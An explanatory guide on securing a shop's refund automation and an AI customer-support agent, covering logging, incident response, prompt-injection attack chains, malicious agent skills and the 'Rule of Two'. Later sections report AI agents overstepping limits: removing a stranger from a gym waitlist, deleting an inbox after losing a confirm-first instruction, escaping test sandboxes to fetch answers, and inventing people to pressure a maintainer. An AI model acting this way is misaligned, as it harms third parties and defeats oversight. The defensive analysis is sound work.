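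The shop should therefore put its strictest control in the payment system and let only that system's administrator create tokens. Without a token, version B might still send customers embarrassing emails, but it couldn't issue refunds by itself, whichever computer it ran on. An employee who is allowed to issue refunds by hand could still let a program use her logged-in session, which is a reason to watch staff accounts too.

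### What to log, and who may change it

Version A has permission to run, but the shop still needs to know what it does. ASD's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies from eight other countries, recommends recording details such as the exact time, the device, the account, the network addresses and the command. For each refund, version A's log should also contain the email's reference number, the order, the amount and the warehouse's record of the return. The log should include refused requests too, because an intruder often has to try several things before one works. It should never contain the tokens.

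All the systems should use the same clock, preferably set to Coordinated Universal Time. If the payment system's clock is an hour behind the mail provider's, a genuine refund will appear to come before the email that requested it.

A company that can't collect every log at once should start with its most important systems. ASD and its partners rank critical systems and data first and users' computers tenth. The shop would therefore start with its payment system and customer database.

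The same guide warns that companies can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that default storage periods are often too short. A program this small can easily store its logs for that long, since five 500-byte entries for each of 300 emails a day come to 0.75 megabytes daily, or about 0.4 gigabytes over 18 months. The entries identify customers' orders, so the shop should limit who can read them.

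The program must not be able to alter its own logs, because an intruder who took it over could then delete the record of his refunds. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend isolating AI agents and giving them no write access to logs. Other systems then have to record what the program does. At the shop, the payment system, the customer database and the outbound filter each record version A's requests.

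The script's own entries are still useful because they connect each refund to an email. The log server can accept new entries from the script without letting it change or delete old ones. The server should also send an alert if the entries stop, since an intruder who can't erase the log may try to stop the logging. Whoever maintains the script shouldn't administer the log server.

### Why misuse of a valid token is hard to see

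Staff need a baseline, a description of the program's normal activity, before they can recognise anything unusual. They can build one from a few weeks of logs, after checking that the program worked properly during that time. Each day, Version A handles about 300 emails and pays about 40 refunds, always from the same server.

If refunds arrive independently, a day with 60 or more would happen by chance less than once a year, so 60 seems a sensible level for an alert. Real refunds cluster after weekends and holidays, so staff should compare each Monday with earlier Mondays and expect more refunds in January.

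But an intruder could add 15 refunds of 200 euros to a normal day and take 3,000 euros without triggering that alert. To the payment system, each refund would be a permitted request from the right account. Microsoft warns that an attacker with an agent's valid credentials often looks like legitimate automation. ASD and its partners describe the same difficulty with "living off the land", in which attackers use tools already on a machine, such as PowerShell, so that their activity looks harmless.

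More sensitive alerts produce more false alarms. An alert that wrongly flags 1 percent of customer lookups would go off three times a day, and staff would soon stop reading it.

Counts work less well than checks against facts that the intruder can't change. The morning comparison with the warehouse's records would reveal all 15 false refunds, because nobody returned the goods. An alert on any use of the payment token from an address other than the server's would catch most thieves who copied it.

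The shop can also add invented customers to the database and alert staff when anyone opens their records. With 100 decoys among 40,000 records, an intruder who copied 500 records at random would have about a 71 percent chance of opening at least one decoy. Decoys suit version A because it opens only the orders of customers who write in, which invented customers never do.

Version B would be harder to monitor. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an agent may act differently even when its instructions appear identical, and that its logs can be long, repetitive and loosely structured. They recommend recording each tool use in a form people can read, along with every change to the agent's identity or privileges. Staff could then at least find the refund without reading everything the model wrote before it.

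### What to do after a suspected break-in

The team should write the procedure down beforehand, with the names of the people who can carry out each step:

1. **Isolate the host.** The server's administrator disconnects it from the network but leaves it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence that disappears when it shuts down.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** The administrators of the mailbox, customer database and payment system cancel every token the program could have used. They also block its account in the secrets manager.
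3. **Check for changed schedules and permissions.** Staff look for new scheduled tasks, new app consents, extra tokens and rules that forward mail to an outside address.
4. **Rebuild.** After copying the disk and logs for the investigation, the administrator installs a clean system and the last reviewed version of the script, with new tokens.
5. **Review the approval.** The operations director decides whether the program may start again, and under what conditions.

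Isolation comes first because an intruder who still controls the server can request a new token as soon as someone revokes the old one. But isolation doesn't stop the intruder from using tokens already copied elsewhere. If two people are available, one should disconnect the server while the other starts revoking the payment token. If the logs show someone using that token from elsewhere, revoking it is more urgent than isolating the server.

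The third step covers changes that would remain in place after new tokens are issued. Microsoft warns that an attacker may keep control of an agent through new OAuth consents, scheduled runs, altered tasks or tools with permanent approval, without leaving malware behind. An antivirus scan could therefore miss the compromise.

Rebuilding a compromised machine is often safer than cleaning it, because cleaning requires staff to find every change the intruder made. If the intruder made five changes and staff have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, they will find all five only about 59 percent of the time. Rebuilding replaces the whole system, so staff don't have to find the changes on that machine, but they do need a trustworthy copy to start from.

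A rebuild can still fail. If staff reinstall the same unpatched software, the intruder can return the same way. If the intruder changed the script in the code repository, the deployment system will reinstall the altered version. Rebuilding the server also doesn't remove a forwarding rule from the mailbox, so the team checks permissions as well.

Version A is easy to rebuild because the customer data and mail are stored elsewhere. If nobody knows how to reinstall an old accounts server, the company may have to clean it instead and be less sure that the cleaning worked.

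At the final review, the director should ask how the intruder got in and which control should have stopped him. If the program had exceeded its approved permissions before the break-in, she should also ask why nobody noticed. The reviewer then updates the threat model. Staff can answer the mail by hand until the director signs a new approval.

### Twenty minutes or nine hours

Suppose an intruder starts issuing false refunds at 4 p.m. and an alert goes off at once. One team has practised revoking the tokens and kept its inventory entry up to date. The other has done neither, so it must first find out what the tokens give access to. The times below are invented.

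| Step | Rehearsed team | Unrehearsed team |
|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who knows the program | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Find and isolate the machine | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Find out what the tokens open and who can revoke them | Already in the written procedure | 6 hours |
| Revoke all three tokens and test them | 10 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 9 hours |

The unrehearsed team spends two-thirds of its time finding out what the tokens give access to. It may have to read the script, call an employee on holiday and wait for the only person with administrator rights to the payment system. Grafana Labs faced a similar problem on a much larger scale when it spent nearly 30 hours checking exposed credentials.

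In the earlier example, an intruder took 60,000 euros a day, or 2,500 an hour. At that rate, the rehearsed team loses about 830 euros. The unrehearsed team loses 22,500 euros if the payment system has no daily limit. With the daily limit of 5,000 euros, the intruder has to stop at six in the evening but can start again at midnight. By the time the team revokes the payment token at one in the morning, he has taken up to 7,500 euros.

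A faster intruder could use up the daily limit in a few minutes, before even the rehearsed team finished revoking access. The intruder could copy customer records just as quickly if the database has no lookup limit. Fast revocation mainly prevents losses that would otherwise continue for hours or days, so the limits are still necessary.

### Measuring whether enforcement works

A company can follow its enforcement with four figures. The examples are for a company that knows of 200 programs.

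| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of automation with a confirmed owner | 170 of 200, or 85 percent | It leaves out programs that nobody has found |
| Time from alert to the last revoked token | 20 minutes in a rehearsal | A weekday rehearsal is a poor guide to a Saturday night |
| Exceptions past their expiry date | 3 of 12 | It falls to zero if managers renew everything without looking |
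| Unapproved programs found per month | 14 | It falls when staff search less |

For the first measure, staff have to keep comparing the inventory with what is running. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend doing this regularly for agents, and denying access to any that aren't registered. The owner should also confirm the role from time to time, since some of the 170 may have left the company.

Measurements of the time to revoke should include the slowest cases as well as the average. If nine rehearsals take 20 minutes each and the tenth takes nine hours, the average is 72 minutes, which is not close to any of the actual times.

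ASD expects companies to keep exceptions to a minimum, document and approve them, and review them regularly. Deadlines work better when access ends automatically. At level two of the Essential Eight, companies must disable privileged access to systems and applications after 45 days without use, and after 12 months unless someone confirms it is still needed. The shop could set version A's access to end on the 90-day expiry date and warn the owner two weeks earlier.

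The number of unapproved programs found is the hardest figure to interpret. A rise may mean that employees are ignoring the rules or that staff have improved their searches. To tell the difference, the security team can plant harmless test programs without telling the people who search. If the searchers find seven of ten test programs, they are catching about 70 percent. Finding 14 real programs in the same month would suggest that about 20 existed and six remain hidden. With so few test programs, the estimate is rough. The estimate of hidden programs will also be too low if the test programs are easier to find than real ones, such as a script with an ordinary name on a support employee's laptop.

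## Adapting the checks when the automation is an AI agent

Suppose the support team now proposes version B, the AI agent, because it could answer the unusual emails that version A, the fixed script, passes to a person. The reviewer can reuse much of his work on version A, but not the checks that depend on knowing in advance what the program will do.

### Which checks carry over

Version B is still software that runs on a machine and logs in to accounts, so it needs an owner and an inventory entry. Strangers must not be able to reach its control page, a rule that many OpenClaw owners broke. It also needs its own accounts, with as little access as possible. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that before a company introduces any agent, it should have controls such as least privilege and credentials that expire when a job ends.

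| Check | Version A, the fixed script | Version B, the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Six fields | The same fields, plus the model, its instructions and its tools |
| Open interfaces | Strangers cannot connect | No change |
| Identity | Its own accounts and replaceable tokens | No change |
| Least privilege | Limits on lookups and refunds | The same limits, which now matter more |
| Threat model | The email text is one of five trust boundaries | Everything the model reads crosses a trust boundary |
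| Change review | A colleague reads the changed code | The code doesn't determine what the model will choose |
| Testing | Each test has one correct result | The same email can lead to different actions |
| Human approval | Staff handle whatever the script can't match | Staff also have to judge actions that the model proposes |

Threat modelling, change review, testing and approval all need rework for the same reason, which is that text can steer a language model.

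### Everything the model reads can steer it

Version A uses only the order number from an email, but Version B's model reads the whole email, and any part of it could act as an instruction. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that web pages, documents and images can also contain instructions.

For version B, untrusted text can arrive through:

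- the email and its attachments
- the customer's record, including delivery instructions that the customer typed
- replies from the agent's tools
- anything the agent saved while handling earlier emails

Customers can type anything into the delivery instructions in their record, and the model may read it weeks later. The record is easy to overlook because the database belongs to the shop.

The reviewer can keep the threat table from version A and add rows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, still recommends STRIDE, along with tracing each path from untrusted text to a harmful action and identifying a control outside the model that limits the harm. On the path from a stranger's email to a refund, that control could be the payment system's limit or the broker's check of the warehouse's records.

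Code review is less useful for version B than for version A. A colleague who reads version A's code can see that the return check runs before every refund. In version B, the same rule might be an English instruction to refund only returned goods. The model will probably follow it most of the time, but nobody can confirm from the instruction that it always will. The model's behaviour can also change when its provider updates it, even if the shop has changed nothing. The return check therefore belongs in ordinary code outside the model, where a colleague can still review it.

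Testing has limits too. If version B handles 300 test emails correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or three emails a day, at the 95 percent confidence level. This estimate assumes that real emails resemble the test emails, but an attacker will look for wording that nobody tested. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

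### How an email becomes a refund

A prompt injection attack on version B could go like this:

1. An attacker emails the support team and includes text meant for the model.
2. The model reads that text alongside the employee's instructions and treats it as another instruction.
3. It issues a refund, or looks up other customers and puts their details in its reply.
4. The payment system and the customer database accept the requests, because version B's tokens are valid.
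5. The logs show ordinary activity from the usual account.

The attacker never logs in to anything, because version B acts as the confused deputy.

A harmful request can come from inside the company and look routine. In an example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent that installs updates can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions let it delete the logs no matter who asks.

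Many companies sell filters that try to detect malicious instructions. Willison is suspicious of claims that these filters catch 95 percent of attacks, and he considers 95 percent a failing grade in web security. If a filter had an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who sent 20 differently worded emails would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through, and 20 emails would hardly stand out among 300 a day.

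Determined attackers do better than that. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The researchers adjusted their attacks after each failure and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Participants in a 500-person competition with a 20,000-dollar prize fund defeated all 12.

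That paper dates from October 2025, and newer models may be harder to steer. But in August 2026 OpenAI was still advising companies to treat whatever an agent reads as untrusted, and called instructions alone "a weak defense". A filter is worth having if it is cheap, but the shop shouldn't rely on one to protect its payments.

### How an extension leads to lasting control

OpenClaw and similar agents can also install add-ons called skills. Microsoft describes a plausible five-step attack that uses a malicious skill. The last column of the table combines Microsoft's advice with controls the shop already uses.

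| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | An attacker publishes a malicious skill in a public registry, sometimes disguised as a useful tool | A company list of approved skills |
| Installation | A developer, or the agent itself, installs the skill | A person's approval, as for any other outside code |
| Access to saved state | The attacker gets the agent's tokens and settings, and may change the instructions it follows in later sessions | An isolated machine, with tokens stored elsewhere |
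| Use of valid access | The attacker uses the tokens through the services' normal interfaces | Narrow permissions and limits in each service |
| Lasting control | The attacker adds a scheduled task, an app consent or a permanently approved tool | Regular checks of the settings, and a rebuild |

The early steps resemble the npm attacks on developers' machines, but here the attacker can also change an instruction that the agent may then follow every day.

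Malicious skills have been common. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Koi Security first audited 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public registry and found that 341 of them, or 12 percent, were malicious. The count of malicious skills reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. These figures count published skills rather than installations, so they don't show how many people were affected.

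Microsoft points out that if many agents regularly read the same online feed, one malicious post can reach all of them. An attacker may therefore not need a skill.

Version B installs no skills, so this attack can't start unless the employee adds one, perhaps to translate emails. An approved tool can also change. OpenAI warns that an update may let a connection that only reads data today change data too. The shop should therefore keep any new ability in an existing tool switched off until someone has reviewed it, as it would with a new tool.

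### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Before anyone builds an agent, a reviewer can check whether the design gives it access to private data, lets it read untrusted content and allows it to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

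| Property in Meta's rule | Version B |
|---|---|
| It processes untrusted input | It reads email from anyone |
| It can access sensitive systems or private data | It can open 40,000 customer records and use the payment system |
| It can change something or communicate externally | It sends email and issues refunds |

Version B has all three, so it fails both tests. Under Meta's rule, such an agent needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

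Meta shows three ways to redesign an email assistant, each of which removes or restricts one property. For version B, they would work as follows:

- **Read only trusted senders.** This is useless for customer support, because most customers are strangers.
- **Remove the sensitive data.** The agent could answer general questions about delivery and returns, but nothing about a particular order.
- **Prevent independent action.** The agent could read emails and records, then draft replies and refunds for a person to approve.

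Both tests leave gaps. The trifecta covers only data theft. If version B could issue refunds but not send email, it might pass that test and still pay a fraudster. Meta's rule catches this case because a refund changes something. Willison welcomed that improvement, but in an addition quoted in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that an agent can do harm without any private data if it reads untrusted text and can change things. For example, an agent limited to general questions could still promise customers refunds the shop doesn't owe.

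Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule is also yes-or-no, so access to one customer record counts the same as access to 40,000.

That matters because the shop could limit all three properties instead of removing one. Suppose version B starts a new session for each email and receives a token for only that customer's record. It can reply only to the address on the order, and the broker allows a refund only if the warehouse has booked the return. Version B would still break Meta's rule, read strictly, but an attacker who writes about his own order could get little more than his own data and money the shop already owed him. If he wrote under another customer's name, the reply would go to that customer.

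This design nearly follows David C's rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person who wrote the text it reads. The design wouldn't stop the model from sending a rude or incorrect reply.

### What IBM's testers found

Agents from large companies can have serious flaws, even though their developers work under stricter coding standards and more formal reviews than those of hobby projects such as OpenClaw. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025, which found serious flaws in both products.

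One was an assistant for software developers that read bug reports on GitHub and suggested fixes whenever a developer tagged a report. The testers considered an attacker who could read the code and file reports but not change the code. They found that this attacker could hide instructions in a report that the assistant would read but a developer viewing the web page would not see. The instructions could distort the suggested fix and run the attacker's commands on the machine that hosted the assistant. From there, the testers could reach storage that held copies of other projects' code.

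The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own project before trying a more valuable one.

The other product was a platform where users could build their own agents and run code with few restrictions, on the assumption that they would add safeguards before using an agent for real work. In one test the model identified some code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a separate tool without involving the model, so a safer model would not have fixed the problem. Files remained after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

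The testers then asked the developers which protections they had relied on. Eykholt and colleagues explain why three of them failed:

- **User approval.** The assistant's developers argued that anyone who tagged a report consented to everything the assistant then did. But the person tagging it couldn't see the hidden instructions and had no way of knowing what they were agreeing to.
- **Pattern matching.** The assistant compared each command with lists of permitted and forbidden ones. Some permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs, and a command that matched the permitted list skipped the check for forbidden ones.
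- **Existing infrastructure.** The assistant ran on cloud systems that had previously hosted ordinary applications, with monitoring for unusual behaviour. The monitoring raised no alarm, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

The failure of the existing infrastructure is the most relevant to the shop, because the shop has already approved a managed server for version A and the support team could reasonably ask to run version B on it. The reviewer should retest the server's restrictions from the position of someone who controls the agent. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, restricting outgoing connections, and recording the agent's internal steps as well as its effects.

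Two tests by one team can't show how common these flaws are. The testers also had the assistant's source code, though they say this only sped up the work. The findings are more useful as a list of protections that a reviewer should test before accepting.

### Harm without an attacker

In August 2026 an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a way around the booking limit and reserved classes months ahead, according to Information Age. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system did not stop one customer from cancelling another's place. The agent used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

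Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to remove anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the agent couldn't reverse it. The agency calls the behaviour specification gaming, or achieving the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. It advises people to approve and monitor an agent's actions, especially where other users are involved. Much of the published detail comes from what the man told ABC News, so it is hard to judge exactly how the agent reached its decision.

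A fixed script would have tried to book the class and then stopped. Version B could behave more like the gym agent. If its instructions are to settle complaints quickly, it might refund a customer whose parcel is late, even though nobody has returned anything. The customer's email would be honest, so a filter for malicious text would not flag it.

A spending limit doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and tries to renew a document-signing subscription before it lapses, so that its work can continue. The supplier and amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends tying an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for anything beyond that task.

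Some evidence suggests that agents often exceed their authority. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates, 65 percent said that agents at their organisation had acted outside their intended scope. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) divides this group into the 29 percent of respondents who reported measurable impact and the 35.6 percent who caught the problem before it caused material harm. According to TechInformed, just over a third knew of no such action and 1 percent were unsure.

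EMA prepared the research for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. The company's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the sample as leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, all of which were deploying or evaluating agents. The 65 percent is a share of organisations, so a company where one agent once opened the wrong file could count the same as one where agents misbehave daily. The headline figures also don't separate attacks from mistakes.

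In the Zenity-commissioned survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8 percent of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. "Never" is a stronger claim than knowing of no incident, so this result may not be as much worse than EMA's as it sounds. Both surveys suggest that a large company with many agents should expect some to exceed their limits and should know how it would find out. In EMA's survey, 54.5 percent needed hours and manual work to detect and contain an agent action that exceeded its limits.

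### Familiar weaknesses or new ones?

Experts disagree about how far agents need their own security controls. ASD's ACSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, since they run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. Eykholt and colleagues likewise write that many agent vulnerabilities are "not fundamentally novel".

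EMA's survey gives this view some support, because many companies haven't finished familiar work such as limiting access and keeping an inventory. Mascellino reports that 94 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 percent set agents up with least privilege. About 47 percent lacked a reliable inventory of agents.

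Microsoft argues that agents differ from the automation most security teams already know how to secure, because whoever decides on an action isn't always the one who carries it out. OpenAI writes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions a company has authorised. On this view, a company has to check each important action when the agent attempts it. Only about a third of the organisations in EMA's survey did so.

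Microsoft and OpenAI both sell products for companies that use agents, but ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend checking authorisation for each request. They concede that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. Their five categories of risk help show where existing controls are enough. The examples and the judgements in the last column are specific to version B.

| Category | What it covers | Example for version B | Do version A's controls cover it? |
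|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone misuses its identity | It can open 40,000 records to answer one customer | Yes |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, or the system checks permissions only at the start | It can still open a customer's record after the ticket closes | Yes, with the broker |
| Behaviour | The agent acts unexpectedly, either by itself or because someone manipulates it | It refunds a late parcel that nobody returned | Only partly, through limits and the return check |
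| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents, tools and data | Another agent trusts its incorrect summary and closes a complaint | Only partly, through separate machines and accounts |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell why something happened or who is responsible | The log shows a wrong reply but not what led the model to write it | Only partly, through the logs and a named owner |

Despite the disagreement, the shop should start with the familiar controls, because a refund limit works whether an intruder, a misleading email or the model's own mistake caused the refund. These controls don't determine what the model should do within those limits, so the shop needs the new checks for that.

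### One hour of approvals a day

Human approval is the most common answer to unpredictable behaviour, and for version B it seems to take little staff time. If 10 percent of the 300 daily emails need a person for two minutes each, staff would spend an hour a day on those 30 emails. The program would still save about 24 of the 25 hours they would need to answer everything themselves. Checking all 300 drafts at the same speed would take ten hours and still save 15.

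If the model chooses which 30 emails need approval, an attacker can include a sentence that causes it to skip approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when it needs approval. The shop could write rules in ordinary code that require a person to approve any refund above 100 euros and any reply that offers another form of compensation.

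Keeping people attentive is harder. At 30 requests a day, staff see 900 in a month. If one is fraudulent, they will have already approved hundreds of harmless ones and learned that approving is safe, which is called approval fatigue. Meta says a design that follows its Rule of Two can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither Meta nor the agencies measure how quickly people's attention fades, so the shop has to measure this itself.

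The system can record how long each decision takes, since someone who gets through all 30 in five minutes spends ten seconds on each instead of two minutes. The reviewer can also add a few false requests each month and count how many the staff refuse.

The information an approver sees matters as much as the time they spend reviewing it. The developer in the IBM test could have read the bug report for an hour without seeing the hidden text. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data or money would go. For a refund, the screen should show the price and return status directly from the shop's own systems, because a summary written by the model could repeat whatever the attacker wanted the approver to believe.

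In a survey reported by The Paypers, 53 percent of companies let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but required human review for higher-risk ones, while 24 percent kept a person involved in most tasks and 13 percent had fully autonomous agents. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38 percent required a person's approval and only 11 percent blocked the action automatically. Blocking is better for a hard limit. If refunds are capped at 200 euros, nobody needs to review one for 201, and each unnecessary approval request adds to reviewers' fatigue.

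Some developers of coding agents are reducing approvals further. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. In this mode, the agent can act without asking the user each time. That may be reasonable for code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but the shop can't be sure of recovering a refund it has paid to a fraudster.

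Approval also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. By the time version B shows someone a draft reply, it has already opened the customer's record and sent the contents to the model provider. Only a token with narrow access can stop the model from reading other customers' records before it writes the draft.

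## Choosing between a ban, an isolated trial and staged access for AI agents

The reviewer knows which checks version B, the AI agent, needs, but he still has to recommend how much to let it do. A company can ban an agent, try it in isolation from real systems and data, or give it real work in stages. It can also choose differently for each agent. The shop could ban OpenClaw from work laptops and still test version B, because an agent with three fixed tools is much easier to limit than an assistant that runs commands and installs add-ons.

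### Bans

A ban is the fastest response, since a security team can announce one before it fully understands the software. OpenClaw took its current name at the end of January 2026, and by February 8 the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told employees not to use it at work. Kakao said it wanted to protect "the company's information assets" (Seo, 2026, *AI Freely Controls Computers*), and its restriction covers its internal network and work devices.

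CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* bans OpenClaw from every laptop, server and other environment the company manages. The company considers such tools an unacceptable risk because, unlike ordinary chatbots, they can connect to email, change files, run commands and install extensions. The alert also lists OpenClaw's earlier names, including Moltbot, to make clear that they refer to the same program.

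In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings about OpenClaw. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, describes some notices that barred employees from installing the software on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network, and others that only required prior approval.

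Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that build on OpenClaw. The two policies can be reconciled because a start-up's test machine usually holds much less data than a bank's office computer. China's national vulnerability database also published security guidelines that week, according to *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* in Tom's Hardware.

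Early bans were reasonable given the state of the software. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, cites a count of more than 400 known OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April, over ten of them critical. The count is a poor way to compare OpenClaw with other programs, because popular software attracts more people looking for flaws. But OpenClaw's developers had released over 100 updates by then, and a company that allowed the software would have had to keep up with them. A ban also makes sense for a company that has no spare machine for a trial or no one with time to monitor it.

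Banning one product does not cover similar products. The security vendor Adversa AI names Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw, but The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* describes an incident with a similar in-house agent. An engineer used the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and it posted an answer on an internal forum without approval. As a result, employees could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to access. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

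A company may also support a product that its own staff can't use. Digital Today reports that Kakao has added OpenClaw support to PlayMCP, its platform for tools that AI agents can call. PlayMCP is a service for developers, and this support doesn't mean that Kakao has lifted its ban on using OpenClaw on work devices.

### Does a ban drive use underground?

Adversa AI argues that blocking agents is the wrong response, because when some firms banned ChatGPT, employees still tried to use it, directly or through other services, and most organisations later adopted similar tools. Adversa AI sells AI security, so it gains if companies secure agents instead of banning them. Its argument also relies on an analogy between agents and software that mostly produced text.

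OpenClaw use in South Korea was growing even as more technology companies banned it, according to Asia Business Daily. That growth was among users in general, so it doesn't show that Kakao's employees moved the software to their own computers. The finding that 71 percent of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools doesn't show this either, because it doesn't compare employers that ban such tools with employers that allow them.

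The risk is plausible enough that a company should consider it when writing a ban. An employee who hides an agent won't ask for help when something goes wrong. Some of the Chinese notices told staff to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The shop could do the same and promise not to punish anyone who reports an agent within 30 days. It should also offer an approved way to do the work, or the support team will still have 300 emails a day and a reason to automate them. The payment system's administrator can help enforce the ban by refusing to create tokens for unapproved agents.

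If the ban was a mistake, the security team will probably find more unapproved agents with each equally thorough search, or receive requests from several teams for exceptions for the same task. A rise in the first month is harder to interpret because some of it will come from employees admitting that they use unapproved agents.

### Isolated trials

An isolated trial lets a company learn about an agent before the agent can do much damage. The IMDA case study draws on the experience of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Like Microsoft's conditions for a trial, it calls for a separate machine and dedicated accounts. It adds several conditions that a reviewer could easily overlook:

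- **Keep the off switch out of the agent's reach.** The agent must not be able to change the system that stops it, limits its connections or records its actions.
- **Hide the real credentials.** The agent sends each request with a placeholder, and a proxy replaces the placeholder with a short-lived token.
- **Restrict who can give orders.** In a shared Slack channel, OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone who can post there.
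- **Save the logs.** By default, OpenClaw writes them to a temporary folder that the computer empties at each restart.
- **Set the pass marks first.** The team decides what counts as a failure before it starts testing.

IMDA also recommends negative tests, in which staff ask the agent to do something forbidden and check that it can't. A network rule may have no effect if another setting on the machine overrides it. A container or virtual machine may not provide enough isolation by itself, so the company should also limit outgoing connections and log what the agent does.

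Some attacks take longer than a short trial. In one of IMDA's examples, an attacker plants two harmless-looking instructions in an agent's long-term memory on separate occasions. One is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Nothing happens until somebody asks for a financial report. Testers should therefore let the agent keep its memory for part of the trial and inspect that memory at the end.

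IMDA wants companies to enforce human approval in the system itself where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email inbox at high speed (Krebs on Security, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Willison quotes her explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when it shortens its record of a long conversation to make room.

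If the mail service had required a separate confirmation for every deletion, the lost instruction would have mattered much less. The shop can test for this by giving version B a long series of emails and then asking it to do something that needs approval. Staff should refuse approval and watch whether the agent stops or looks for another way to do it.

The case study is more useful as a checklist than as evidence. It pools the participants' advice without reporting how many agents they tried, how often the agents failed, or which precautions prevented harm. The advice carries weight because it comes from a variety of organisations and closely agrees with that of Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies.

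A trial with invented customers is also limited because the employee who invents them will write the kind of email she expects. Real customers forget their order numbers, attach the wrong photograph and complain about two parcels at once. Testers may connect the real mailbox "just for a day" to make the trial realistic, which ends the isolation before anyone has approved real access. A trial can also drag on. If version B has passed every test and staff are still typing each reply by hand three months later, someone should decide what happens next.

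### When expert testers misjudged the risk

An isolated trial works only if the test environment is as isolated as the testers believe. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards switched off. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI hosted and used it to reach the internet. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to get the solution to the test.

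OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's instructions had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection on, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

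The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had deliberately allowed internet access in a test that same month. In the most serious case reported in AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it.

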